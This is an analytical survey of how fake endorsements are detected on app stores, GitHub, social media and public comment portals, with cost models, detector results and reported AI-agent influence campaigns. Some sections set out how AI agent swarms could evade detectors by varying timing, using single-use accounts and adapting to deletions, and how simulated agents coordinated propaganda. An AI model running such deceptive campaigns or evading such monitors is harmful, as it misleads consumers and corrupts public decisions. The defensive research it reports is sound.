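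Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, similarly varied how often synthetic accounts reappeared in real Amazon data, and the AUC of their rating-based method rose from 0.500 to 0.797 as reuse increased. They did not let the accounts respond to the detector, and they exclude disposable accounts from the method's scope. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated AI agents on the social network Moltbook, considers an attacker who changes timing, group size and targets to avoid detection, but does not measure how well such an attacker would do.

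App-store sellers can see which reviews disappear and adjust, as the services that traded Facebook likes did, but these experiments leave out that feedback. A more realistic experiment would let an attacker lose some accounts, adjust and try again over several rounds, while the researchers measured the cost of each successful review. A detector whose recall fell from 95% to 60% might still be useful if evading it tripled the seller's costs.

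### Language models that judge reviews

Platforms already use language models to help catch fraud, and their reports include results from live operation against real sellers, which the experiments lack. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Chinese online retailer JD.com.

JARVIS starts with a suspicious review and finds the 25 most similar ones, comparing both text and images. It then looks up the accounts, devices and IP addresses behind them and adds other reviews from around the same time that share any of these. A language model receives this evidence and returns a verdict, a risk score and an explanation. JD.com acts automatically on high-risk cases and sends medium-risk ones to staff.

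On 300,000 reviews, JARVIS had 98.8% precision and 90.1% recall, compared with 95.3% and 83.0% for the existing system. It therefore missed about 10% of the known fakes, while the existing system missed 17%. Removing the accounts, devices and other shared details hurt performance more than removing the similar reviews. Lu and colleagues don't say how they labelled the reviews or what share were fake.

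They also tested FraudSquad on this collection, after replacing BERT with another model. Its precision was 68.6% and its recall 60.1%. Even allowing for the changed model, this is a large drop from its results on injected fakes, which suggests that those results overstate how well FraudSquad would work on another store's real reviews.

In a live comparison, JARVIS caught 27% more reviews than JD.com's existing system and reduced the time staff spent checking each case by 75%. Its verdict was correct and its explanation persuasive in 96.4% of cases. *Traceable LLM Reasoning for Fake-Order Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a similar gain for fake orders. In a four-week trial, its system, DeepScrub, cut the first stage of manual review by 94%, with estimated savings of nearly one million yuan a year. A store that can check more cases can investigate weaker suspicions.

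Neither trial shows how well the systems catch AI-written reviews. Lu and colleagues don't separate AI-written fakes from human-written ones, and DeepScrub classifies orders rather than reviews. But much of JARVIS's evidence comes from shared accounts and devices, which a better writing model would not change.

JARVIS could still miss a slow campaign. JD.com adds more than 1.5 million reviews to its database every day, but runs the full system only when review statistics look abnormal or an employee requests a check. The database keeps reviews for only 30 days. If a seller posts a few reviews a month, the statistics may never look abnormal, and by the time someone requests a check, most of the similar reviews will no longer be in the database.

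## The argument that detection carries over, premise by premise

Experiments have not yet shown whether the older signals would catch an AI-run campaign that adapts to being caught. The case that they would rests largely on an economic argument with five premises:

1. A campaign must shift an app's average rating, its rank or its number of ratings.
2. That takes many ratings in a limited time.
3. Usable accounts cost money, so sellers reuse them.
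4. Reuse leaves links between accounts and between the clients' apps.
5. None of this depends on who writes the reviews.

If all five premises are true, a detector that ignores the text should catch an AI-run campaign about as well as one run by people. The argument is weakest for small apps, which a few ratings can boost, and for accounts cheap enough for a seller to discard.

### How many ratings a campaign needs

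Suppose an app has N ratings with an average of μ, and a seller adds k five-star ratings. The new average is (Nμ + 5k) ÷ (N + k). Setting this equal to a target τ and solving for k gives

k = N(τ − μ) ÷ (5 − τ)

An app with 200 ratings and an average of 3.6 needs 200 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 150 five-star ratings to reach 4.2. An app with ten ratings and the same average needs eight. The costs below are based on a price of 80 cents a rating, about what sellers charged in 2017 for an Android rating without text.

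| Ratings the app already has | Five-star ratings to go from 3.6 to 4.2 | Cost | One-star ratings to go from 4.2 to 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | $6.40 | 3 |
| 200 | 150 | $120 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | $6,000 | 2,308 |

Sabotaging a competitor takes less than a third as many ratings, because one star is much further from these averages than five stars. Google Play gives recent ratings more weight, so changing an old app's average there takes fewer new ratings than the formula predicts.

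Eight ratings could arrive one a week over two months, and a detector sensitive enough to detect that would also flag many honest apps. Even eight five-star ratings in a row prove little. If 45% of an app's honest ratings have five stars, the chance that any given eight all do is about 1 in 600. Among 500,000 small apps, that would happen to more than 800 by chance.

But the app would still have only 18 ratings. Apple's search ranking also depends on how many ratings an app has, and going from ten to 1,000 takes 990 ratings, however many stars each one gives. A seller can quietly improve a small app's average with a few ratings, but improving its rank probably takes far more.

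The claim about limited time is also only partly true. It applies to a developer with a launch date, but not to one who wants to keep an app at 4.2 stars when its users would rate it 3.6. That takes three fake five-star ratings for every four honest ones. If the app gets four honest ratings a day, three more are unlikely to look like a burst. But each account can rate an app only once, so spreading the ratings out doesn't reduce the number of accounts the seller needs, and a year at this rate takes 1,095.

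### From distorted ratings to suspicious accounts

Guo and colleagues' scoring method assumes that campaigns distort ratings and that reused accounts repeatedly appear where ratings are distorted. It first compares a batch of ratings for one item, ignoring who posted them, with the item's usual mix of one- to five-star ratings. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one mix into the other.

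Honest batches also differ from the usual mix by chance, especially small ones. The method therefore subtracts the average distance that chance alone would produce in a batch of that size. Only then does it look up the accounts. An account's score is the sum of the results for every batch it took part in:

S = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here d is a batch's distance after the subtraction, and a is the number of ratings the account posted in that batch.

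Suppose five apps each normally get 10% one-star, 10% two-star, 10% three-star, 20% four-star and 50% five-star ratings. For a batch of ten ratings, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.4.

| App | Ratings with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars | Distance | After subtracting 0.4 | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 1, 9 | 1.0 | +0.6 | Accounts 1 and 2 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1, 8 | 0.8 | +0.4 | Account 1 |
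| C | 0, 0, 0, 2, 8 | 0.9 | +0.5 | Account 1 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 3, 4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | Account 2 |
| E | 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | Account 2 |

Both accounts posted three ratings, but account 1 scores 1.5 and account 2 scores −0.1. Account 2 happened to rate app A during a campaign, but its ordinary activity elsewhere cancelled that out. The calculation uses no text, so every score would stay the same if a seller replaced its human writers with a language model.

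Guo and colleagues tested the method on real Amazon rating histories for home and kitchen products, but the manipulation was synthetic. In batches of 30 reviews, they replaced six lower ratings with five stars and assigned the changed ratings to invented accounts. They then varied only how many products each invented account had rated.

With one product per account, the AUC was 0.500, no better than guessing. It rose to 0.562 with two products, 0.626 with four, 0.706 with eight and 0.797 with sixteen. This supports the claim that reusing accounts exposes them, but it doesn't show that the scoring method is needed. Counting each account's ratings gave an AUC of 0.998 with two products, because hardly any of the real reviewers in the comparison appeared more than once.

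In a better test, the researchers gave each invented account a twin with the same products, dates and number of ratings, but scored the twin on the original, unmanipulated batches. Counting ratings could not distinguish the invented accounts from their twins, but the method did so with an AUC of 0.744. The researchers also hid invented accounts with eight ratings each among about 1.68 million real ones. To find half of them, an investigator would have to check 5,144 accounts ranked by the method's score, but only 907 ranked by number of ratings. The method seems more useful as an addition to other evidence. In an artificial mixture of two kinds of campaign, combining it with a measure of how many products accounts had in common raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.874.

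Weak campaigns could even make the score misleading. In one set of batches, replacing nine ratings gave an AUC of 0.838, but replacing three gave 0.182, so the manipulated accounts usually looked less suspicious than their twins. A few five-star ratings can bring an unusually poor batch closer to a product's normal mix, and developers may be especially tempted to buy ratings when their app is doing badly.

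The method also needs enough past reviews to estimate an app's usual mix. All the products in the test had at least 300 reviews, and estimating the mix from 60 reviews instead of 120 lowered the AUC from 0.744 to 0.618. An app with ten ratings has no reliable usual mix, so the apps that take the fewest fake ratings to distort are also the hardest to protect this way. Constant campaigns are also difficult to detect. In a simulation, the method separated campaign accounts from ordinary ones perfectly when the campaign was active a fifth of the time, but its AUC was 0.507 when the campaign never paused, because honest accounts then had no undistorted periods to take part in.

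Guo and colleagues exclude disposable accounts from the method's scope. They argue that costly accounts give operators a reason to reuse them, but they don't measure what accounts cost.

### What an account costs

*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a study published in *Science* in December 2025, introduced an index of what vendors charge for the text message that verifies a new account. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average verification between July 2024 and July 2025 cost 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. High SIM card prices and photo ID rules help explain why verification costs so much more in some countries.

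The range of prices widens with older figures and stricter identity checks. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who obtained 2,290 YouTube accounts for $251.90, or 11 cents each, by paying people to open them. *SoK* (2023), a study of ways to verify people online, puts the price of a fake ID at $200.

Suppose a seller owes 50 clients 250 reviews each, or 12,500 in all. The seller needs 12,500 accounts if each posts a single review, but only 250 if each posts one review for every client. At $2.16 a review, the average price among the sellers interviewed in 2018, the orders bring in $27,000.

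| Price of each account | Total if used once | Total if used 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cents (YouTube account, 2018) | $1,375 | $28 |
| 26 cents (US phone verification) | $3,250 | $65 |
| $4.93 (Japanese phone verification) | $61,625 | $1,233 |
| $200 (fake ID) | $2,500,000 | $50,000 |

At the American price, reuse saves $3,185, or about 12% of sales. A seller that expected to lose more than 12% of its reviews because of reuse would do better to buy new accounts. At the Japanese price, using each account once would cost more than twice what the clients pay, so the seller would have to reuse accounts. If every account needed its own fake ID, the seller would lose money even if it used each account 50 times.

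The American figure weakens the argument. The Jerusalem Post quotes Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, as saying of these verifications, "The costs are absolutely trivial." Some phone numbers cost even less. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) studied disposable phone numbers, which let people receive messages without a personal number, and found that people mostly used them to get around account checks. Google and Facebook were among the services still sending codes to them.

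But a verified account can't necessarily post a lasting review. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the use of virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise and block, rather than physical SIM cards. An app-store account also needs access to a phone with the app installed.

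In the 2018 interviews, the two sellers who offered reviews from single-use accounts charged about $6 to $8 more than the average, a premium over 20 times the cost of an American verification. The premium may cover phones, labour and the risk of deletion, or it may be profit. Two quotes are too few to tell which. Sellers can afford to discard a usable account after one review if it costs 26 cents, but if it costs $6 they have to find clients who will pay several times the usual price.

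Buyers also seem to pay more for accounts that platforms already trust. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a site offering "high trust" Google Ads accounts for £5 to £300. Those accounts serve a different purpose, but the prices suggest that an account's standing can be worth far more than the phone number behind it.

### Sharing phone numbers instead of accounts

A seller can also save money by opening several accounts with one phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out how much this saves. If a number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account has other costs of c, then g accounts cost

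K × (g ÷ m, rounded up) + g × c

They apply this to prices for Google accounts from 2013 and 2014. Buying a separate verification code for each of 60 accounts cost $8.74 in total, including the email addresses and human-solved CAPTCHAs. Using SIM cards that each verified five accounts lowered the total to $5.38 at 42 cents per card, or $2.02 at 14 cents. Someone who assumed that every account needed its own number would therefore overestimate the seller's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The model covers accounts that exist at the same time, so it leaves out any further savings from reusing a number later.

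Two accounts that never review the same app may still be linked by a shared phone number on file, which Google can see but outsiders cannot. In the older study that supplied the prices, 58% of the abusive accounts were in clusters of five or more accounts that shared a number.

A limit on accounts per number can remove the saving. In this example, the limit would have to be three at the higher SIM price and one at the lower. A limit of one would inconvenience families who share a phone. Google limits the number of accounts per phone number but doesn't publish the limit. Making numbers more expensive is less fair, because someone with one account pays the whole increase while a seller spreads it over several.

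### What AI makes cheaper

Language models make it easier to pass an account off as a real person's. The persona-building agents that Swarup and colleagues tried to detect write 10 to 20 plausible reviews for each account, and the text costs almost nothing. An agent can also vary when it posts and keep an account active between jobs. At five minutes per account, a person would need more than 1,000 hours a month to maintain 12,500 accounts, and software could do most of that work.

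Other obstacles hardly change. On Google Play, each review in an invented history still requires an install, and AI can't make a new account older. AI can operate a phone but can't pass a check for genuine hardware without one, and it doesn't make SIM cards cheaper. A record of purchases costs at least the price of the purchases, and *SoK* puts fake payment cards at $25 to $300 each. A store that gave paying customers' ratings more weight would raise sellers' costs considerably, but it would also discount the opinions of children and of people who can't afford to buy apps.

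AI reduces the work of running each account, so its main effect on reuse may be to make larger pools of accounts practical. If the seller in the example used 2,500 accounts instead of 250 and chose 250 at random for each client, each account would be used for five clients on average instead of 50. The larger pool would cost $585 more at 26 cents an account. Any two accounts would have an average of 0.5 apps in common instead of 50, well below *FairPlay*'s threshold of three.

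That would greatly weaken a detector that compares pairs of accounts, but not necessarily one that compares apps. Any two of the seller's clients would still share about 25 reviewers. If a store has 100 million reviewers, two unrelated apps with 500 reviewers each should share far fewer than one by chance. Even modest reuse of accounts can therefore leave strong evidence, as long as the store keeps old records and compares all its apps. Only accounts that work for a single client leave no such overlap.

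The claim that none of this depends on the writer therefore holds for the measurements, because shared reviewers and phone numbers mean the same thing whether a person or a model wrote the reviews. But the software that writes the reviews can also run the accounts, which changes how much a seller needs to reuse accounts and phone numbers.

### The warning about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could make coordination much harder to see. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to how people and platforms respond. The agents need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of them, and by varying their posting rhythms they could evade detectors that look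 for accounts acting at the same time.

The paper is about politics, but the same approach could work for reviews. Each agent could spend months reviewing apps that suit its persona, so that a paid review was one of many. The operator could see which reviews the store deleted and adjust the rest of the swarm. Verifications cost 26 cents each, so the operator could use a new account for every client. The accounts would then have no paid jobs in common, and their timing and text would look ordinary. If the phones also looked unrelated, none of the signals described so far would work well.

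Some experimental evidence supports this. In tests by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, spreading AI-written Telegram posts over six hours made a timing detector useless. In their simulation, ordinary channels that saw the campaign's posts also began to repeat its story. In one version of the test, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels in each run, and 11 of them had repeated the story. A successful review campaign might similarly influence what honest customers mention, making them look like part of the campaign.

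Agents can also coordinate without detailed instructions. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network with 50 agents. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and 40 acted as ordinary users. In one version the operators knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they periodically proposed strategies, which another agent combined into a shared plan.

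| Measurement | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links between operators that existed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Not given |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The agents coordinated nearly as much when they were told who their teammates were as when they planned together. One agent said it wanted to reshare a post because several teammates already had. The researchers found consistent results with 500 agents, according to *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026).

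The experiment supports both sides because it shows that a campaign doesn't need a person to direct every account, but also that the operators left the traces network detectors look for. Their overlap in resharing was about three times that of ordinary users. The researchers argue that platforms can detect such joint behaviour even when each post looks genuine.

However, nobody told these agents to hide, and the simulation had no detector that could remove them. Agents that lost accounts for helping each other too openly might learn to do it less. The results also don't transfer easily to app stores, where an account normally reviews an app once and has no posts to reshare.

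It is also unclear whether anyone is running such swarms yet. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale, and they expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, since a swarm that worked as intended would be hard to document.

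For app reviews, a mixed operation might be more troublesome than a fully automated one. Organic workers already have their own phones, numbers and genuine histories, so the organizer doesn't have to pay for accounts. AI could write their reviews and schedule their jobs. But most of these workers will want more than one job, because they want to earn money. Unless organizers keep recruiting new people, the same accounts will serve several clients.

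A swarm has a similar difficulty, because months of careful activity make an account more convincing but also more valuable, and an operator who discards it after one paid review wastes that work. Keeping 12,500 accounts active would also take about 430 phones at the RacketStore average of 29 accounts per phone. At $50 a phone, that is roughly $21,600, most of the seller's $27,000 in sales. The operator could reuse the phones for later orders, but each phone would still link the accounts on it.

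In their 2025 warning, Schroeder and colleagues still recommend trying to detect manipulation, through continuous monitoring for unusual coordination. They describe the aim as making manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered. They also propose testing detectors against simulated swarms, which would let researchers measure how well an adaptive attacker does against them.

Platforms may not want to look hard for fake activity. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers on the simulation study, told Ballon that removing bots could shrink a platform's count of active users. App stores depend less on such counts than social networks do, but they too may hesitate to remove activity that makes their apps look popular.

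### Proof of personhood

Another response is to ensure that every account belongs to a different person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed digital credentials for this purpose in *Personhood credentials*. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on how to design them, describes an issuer that checks that someone is a real person and gives them a credential. The user then proves to a service provider, such as an app store, that they hold one. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without disclosing any other information, lets the user do this without revealing their identity.

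To limit each person to one review per app, the store would also have to recognise when the same credential was used again. It could do this with a code that stayed the same at that store but differed elsewhere, so that companies could not combine their records. The issuer must make sure that nobody gets more than one credential. *Personhood Credentials* describes an approach that identifies people by their iris patterns.

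If this worked, a seller would need 12,500 people for 12,500 single-use accounts, however cheap phone numbers became. Sellers would have to go back to reusing accounts, which would leave links. But a credential would show only that an account was tied to a person, not that the person wrote the review, used the app or acted alone. An organic worker would pass the check, and so would someone who lent their credential to an AI agent.

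Sellers already offer accounts that have passed identity checks. DomainTools found a Chinese-language shop selling TikTok accounts in bulk, including a category labelled "verified under real names". An iris scan at enrolment would not prevent this trade, because a seller could recruit a real person to enrol and then take over the account.

Identity checks could do serious harm to honest people. Schroeder and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that millions of people online lack identification, that biometrics create privacy risks and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. Rules requiring real identities also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need to stay anonymous. Even a review can be sensitive if it shows that someone uses an app for a medical condition or a banned religion. The paper therefore suggests letting verified people post anonymously, rechecking them periodically,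 and charging small subscription fees to deter bot networks.

Charging $1 per account would add $12,500 to a seller's costs if the seller used 12,500 accounts once each, but only $250 if the seller used 250 accounts 50 times each. The fee would strongly encourage reuse, but it would also deter many honest customers, who gain almost nothing from posting a review.

Losing those customers would make the remaining ratings easier to manipulate. The number of fake ratings needed to move an average is proportional to the number of honest ones. If a credential check or a fee drove away half of an app's honest reviewers, a seller would need only half as many accounts to lift its rating by the same amount.

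## Endorsements on platforms without an install or device check

A seller of app reviews needs phones and installs as well as accounts, but many other endorsements don't require a phone or an install. Anyone with an email address can open an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and give a project a star. Some government agencies accept comments on planned rules and permits from people who have no account.

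The seller in the earlier example would pay $3,250 to verify 12,500 accounts at the American price, and another $21,600 for the phones to keep them active. On a platform that never checks for a phone, the seller saves the $21,600, so disposable accounts become affordable and the seller has much less reason to reuse them.

These platforms may also lack the limit of one rating per account. GitHub and Facebook apply it to stars and likes, but an account can post any number of comments, and one person can submit a government web form repeatedly under different names. Comments sent through a form also have no account history, so a co-review graph has nothing to link.

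| Platform | Needed before endorsing | Usual limit | What the operator can see | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | An account and a download or install | One rating per account | Phones, installs, accounts on each phone, IP addresses | Text, stars, dates |
| Shopping sites | An account, sometimes a purchase | One review per account | Orders, payments, devices, IP addresses | Text, stars, dates, purchase badges |
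| Code-sharing sites | An account | One star per account | Logins, IP addresses | Who starred what and when, and other public activity |
| Social media | An account | One like per account, any number of posts | Logins, IP addresses, phones of people who use the app | Posts, times, profiles |
| Public consultations | Often just a name and contact details | None | IP addresses, submission times, contact details | Names and text, if the agency publishes them |

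A purchase is the closest equivalent to an install and usually costs more, but a manufacturer that refunds its reviewers recovers much of the money from the sale of its own product. Social networks can check the phones of people who use their apps, but they also accept posts from web browsers.

### Fake stars on GitHub

Programmers star a GitHub project to bookmark it or show they like it, and other people use star counts to decide which software to trust. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sellers who charged between 10 cents and $1.62 a star in July 2024. By comparison, an Android rating without text already cost about 80 cents in 2017. The most expensive of the seven sellers also quoted the slowest delivery, 7 to 30 days, which fits the higher price BoostLikes charged for Facebook likes delivered slowly.

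The researchers built a detector called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which included 326 million stars. They reasoned that a seller either discards accounts after one job or reuses them, and that reused accounts have to act together to meet delivery dates. StarScout looks for both throwaway accounts and groups of accounts that act together.

To find reused accounts, StarScout runs CopyCatch, Facebook's lockstep detector, with new settings. It searches for at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories (a repository holds a project's code) where each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. In the smallest qualifying group, the average account has starred only five of the ten repositories, so StarScout can still catch a seller who leaves half its accounts unused on each job. It searches six months of data at a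 time, in overlapping blocks, so a group that served nine clients in each block would stay below the ten-repository minimum indefinitely.

To find throwaway accounts, StarScout looks for those whose entire public record is one star, plus at most one other action on the same repository that day. Many real people also open an account, star something and lose interest, so StarScout counts these stars only if a repository has at least 50 of them.

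A final filter separates repositories that probably bought stars from popular ones that fake accounts starred as camouflage. It keeps a repository only if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up over half of that month's total. Suspected fake stars must also make up more than 10% of all the repository's stars.

Before this filter, StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories. Lockstep accounted for 4.93 million and throwaway accounts for 1.06 million. The filter left 18,617 repositories with apparent campaigns, involving 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars, or about 1.2% of all stars in the period. Campaigns were much more common among repositories that were gaining attention. In July 2024, one in six of those that received at least 50 stars had a campaign.

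### How accurate StarScout was

He and colleagues measured recall on a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. StarScout detected 688 of its 847 repositories (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%). This is a good result for a detector that uses only public data, but every repository in the test had more than 50 stars from suspicious accounts. The test did not measure recall on smaller orders, and one of the listed sellers accepted orders of 20.

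Precision was harder to measure because nobody can tell from a star whether someone bought it. The researchers instead checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub.

| Group | Repositories deleted | Accounts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Random comparison | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Throwaway pattern, before the filter | 14.4% | 19.2% |
| Throwaway pattern, after the filter | 79.4% | 72.3% |
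| Lockstep, before the filter | 82.0% | 23.0% |
| Lockstep, after the filter | 90.7% | 48.8% |
| Both patterns, after the filter | 90.4% | 57.1% |

These figures give a rough lower limit on StarScout's precision. If honest repositories that it wrongly flagged disappeared at the ordinary rate of 5%, no more than about 10% of the flagged repositories could have been honest. The same calculation for accounts gives a much weaker limit of about 45%. The 5% rate assumed for repositories is also doubtful, because many deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. GitHub could have removed some of those for copyright or malware whether or not anyone had bought stars for them.

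The results also show a large trade in reused accounts on a platform that requires no phone, even though new accounts are easy to create. Throwaway accounts made up 32% of the 301,000 accounts in campaigns, but each had given only one star, so together they supplied about 96,000 of the 3.81 million stars, or 2.5%. Before the filter, their share was about 18%. The true share could be higher than either figure, because StarScout discards small batches of throwaway accounts, which it can't distinguish from groups of real newcomers.

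Buying stars seems to have done little to help legitimate projects attract real ones. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the following month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association for fake stars became slightly negative. These are correlations, and projects that buy stars may have been worse to begin with.

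### What carries over to another platform

StarScout shows that a lockstep detector can work on a new platform, even without private data. Such a detector groups accounts, so it would not work on a comment form that lets people post without one.

The settings transfer less well to app stores. He and colleagues based the 50-star threshold on sellers' minimum orders and did not test alternatives thoroughly. The minimum of 50 accounts, like Facebook's 200, would be too high to catch some sellers of app reviews. The throwaway rule would work even less well in an app store, where an account with a single review is normal.

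StarScout's findings also come mostly from sellers who made little effort to disguise their accounts. Among accounts in campaigns, 78% did almost nothing except give stars. Another 15% had more convincing activity, such as creating repositories and adding code, and the researchers could not always tell whether these accounts were real. Writing plausible code used to take time and skill, but an AI agent can now do it with little human effort. That would make convincing accounts easier to produce, but it would not change which repositories they had starred together.

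*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) uses simpler signs. It flags a star if at least two of three things are true: the account is no more than seven days old, its profile is blank, or the repository received at least 50 stars in the same hour. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, most flagged stars came from accounts created the same day they gave the star. These could be throwaway accounts, or they could belong to people who joined GitHub because they had heard about the project. An agent could fill in a blank profile in seconds, and a seller could avoid the age sign by creating accounts more than a week in advance.

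He and his colleagues don't think their evidence justifies punishing anyone unless it is combined with private information such as IP addresses. GitHub has that information, and they suggest that GitHub could discount suspicious stars without deleting the accounts. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) has since built StarScout into a broader system for detecting abuse on GitHub.

### AI personas that sell products and politics

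StarScout counts stars, but an AI persona can also influence people by gaining followers and talking to them. Doublespeed, a startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, runs AI-generated influencers on TikTok. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reports that a hacker gained control of more than 1,000 phones the company used to run these influencers. The hacker said he had reported the flaw to Doublespeed on October 31 and still had access when the article appeared. According to Futurism's *Phone Phreaks*, he shared a list of over 400 TikTok accounts, about half of which promoted products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were advertisements.

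A leak exposed this operation, and the leaked details suggest why device evidence might not have. The company had more phones than the list had accounts, so if the list was reasonably complete, Doublespeed could have given every account its own phone, leaving no shared device to detect. The hacker could also see that the phones used proxies. TikTok doesn't require proof that someone endorsing a product in a video has installed it, but Doublespeed evidently still found it worthwhile to pay for phones.

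In politics, Iran, China and two Israeli companies used AI agents to run fake accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. One of the companies, IntelEye, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run agents that commented on the coming Israeli election, for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said this was defensive research, not an influence campaign. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not increased engagement much.

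Cheap accounts may cost more than advertised, because if only one in ten works, each usable account costs ten times the listed price. In *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a US security official instead said that the agents had created thousands of accounts themselves.

The Iranian campaign was much smaller. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026). The accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram profiles. This appears to be the network that US officials described as run by AI agents.

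Thirty-five accounts would be too few for StarScout to detect. Changing a star rating takes many accounts, but a single persona with thousands of followers can reach an audience, so the economic argument about ratings is weaker for influencers.

US intelligence, technology companies and security researchers all noticed the agent-run campaigns, but neither account of the investigation says which signal first revealed them. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company removes covert influence networks for deceiving people about who is behind them, regardless of what they post. Its chapter on scams says that coordination patterns, structural anomalies and information from partners exposed operations that content analysis alone had not. This is some support for looking beyond text, but Meta is describing its own work, and scam accounts may behave differently from political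 ones.

The company that supplies the AI can sometimes help, because it can see activity on its own service before the resulting comments reach any platform. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported that OpenAI had disrupted a Russian operation and an Iranian one that included mass commenting. A provider cannot see this activity when an operator runs an open model on private computers, as the agent-run campaigns did.

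### Public comments under other people's names

Agencies invite public comments to learn what arguments people have and, sometimes, how many people hold them. A campaign can distort the count without opening any social media accounts. In June 2025, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 to reject a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 comments against it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules*.

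A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by GovTech, used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. When the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they had not written to the agency or known about the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). The records and denials exposed the problem without an AI-text detector.

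It isn't clear that AI wrote these comments. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company didn't use AI for this campaign but does offer clients AI tools for personalising messages. We also can't estimate from three denials how many of the 20,000 comments lacked permission, because the available accounts don't give the sample size.

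A case in New Mexico adds evidence about the signals, though it too lacks proof that AI wrote anything. It concerned an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre that Oracle and OpenAI are expected to use. Three residents told Source NM, a local news organisation, that canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts had asked for their opinions and email addresses. None of the residents had supported the project. Soon afterwards, they received emails thanking them for commenting on it.

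The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then examined all 17,419 comments. Bowling (2026) reports Torrez's findings in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise*.

| Group of comments | Number | Internet addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The same letter supporting the project | 10,000 to 10,600 | About 9,000 |
| Comments from the busiest addresses, mostly opposed | About 4,700 | 17 |
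| Comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations | 22 | All from one computer |

A limit on comments per address would have flagged most of the opponents' comments in this table but almost none of the supporters', which a search for identical text would have flagged. Neither result proves fraud. The project's website openly offered a form letter, which real supporters could have sent from their own homes. An advocacy group could also produce thousands of comments from 17 addresses by forwarding its members' letters through a few servers.

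The 22 comments are stronger evidence because they came from one computer under the names of many people and organisations, and several of the officials told Torrez's office that they had not written or authorised them. Most of the form letters also listed out-of-state phone numbers, and many matched a list of supporters associated with the project's website.

Torrez cautioned that his findings did not establish who was responsible for any comment or what they intended. He asked the state's environment department to preserve the records, set the flagged comments aside and mark them as unverified. The department had already changed its comment portal in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

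### The signals that worked

Identical text was a useful signal in New Mexico because thousands of people appeared to send the same letter. A language model could have turned that letter into 10,000 different ones for very little money, and neither text matching nor a limit per address would have caught them. The phone numbers, the list of supporters and the residents' denials would still have been available as evidence.

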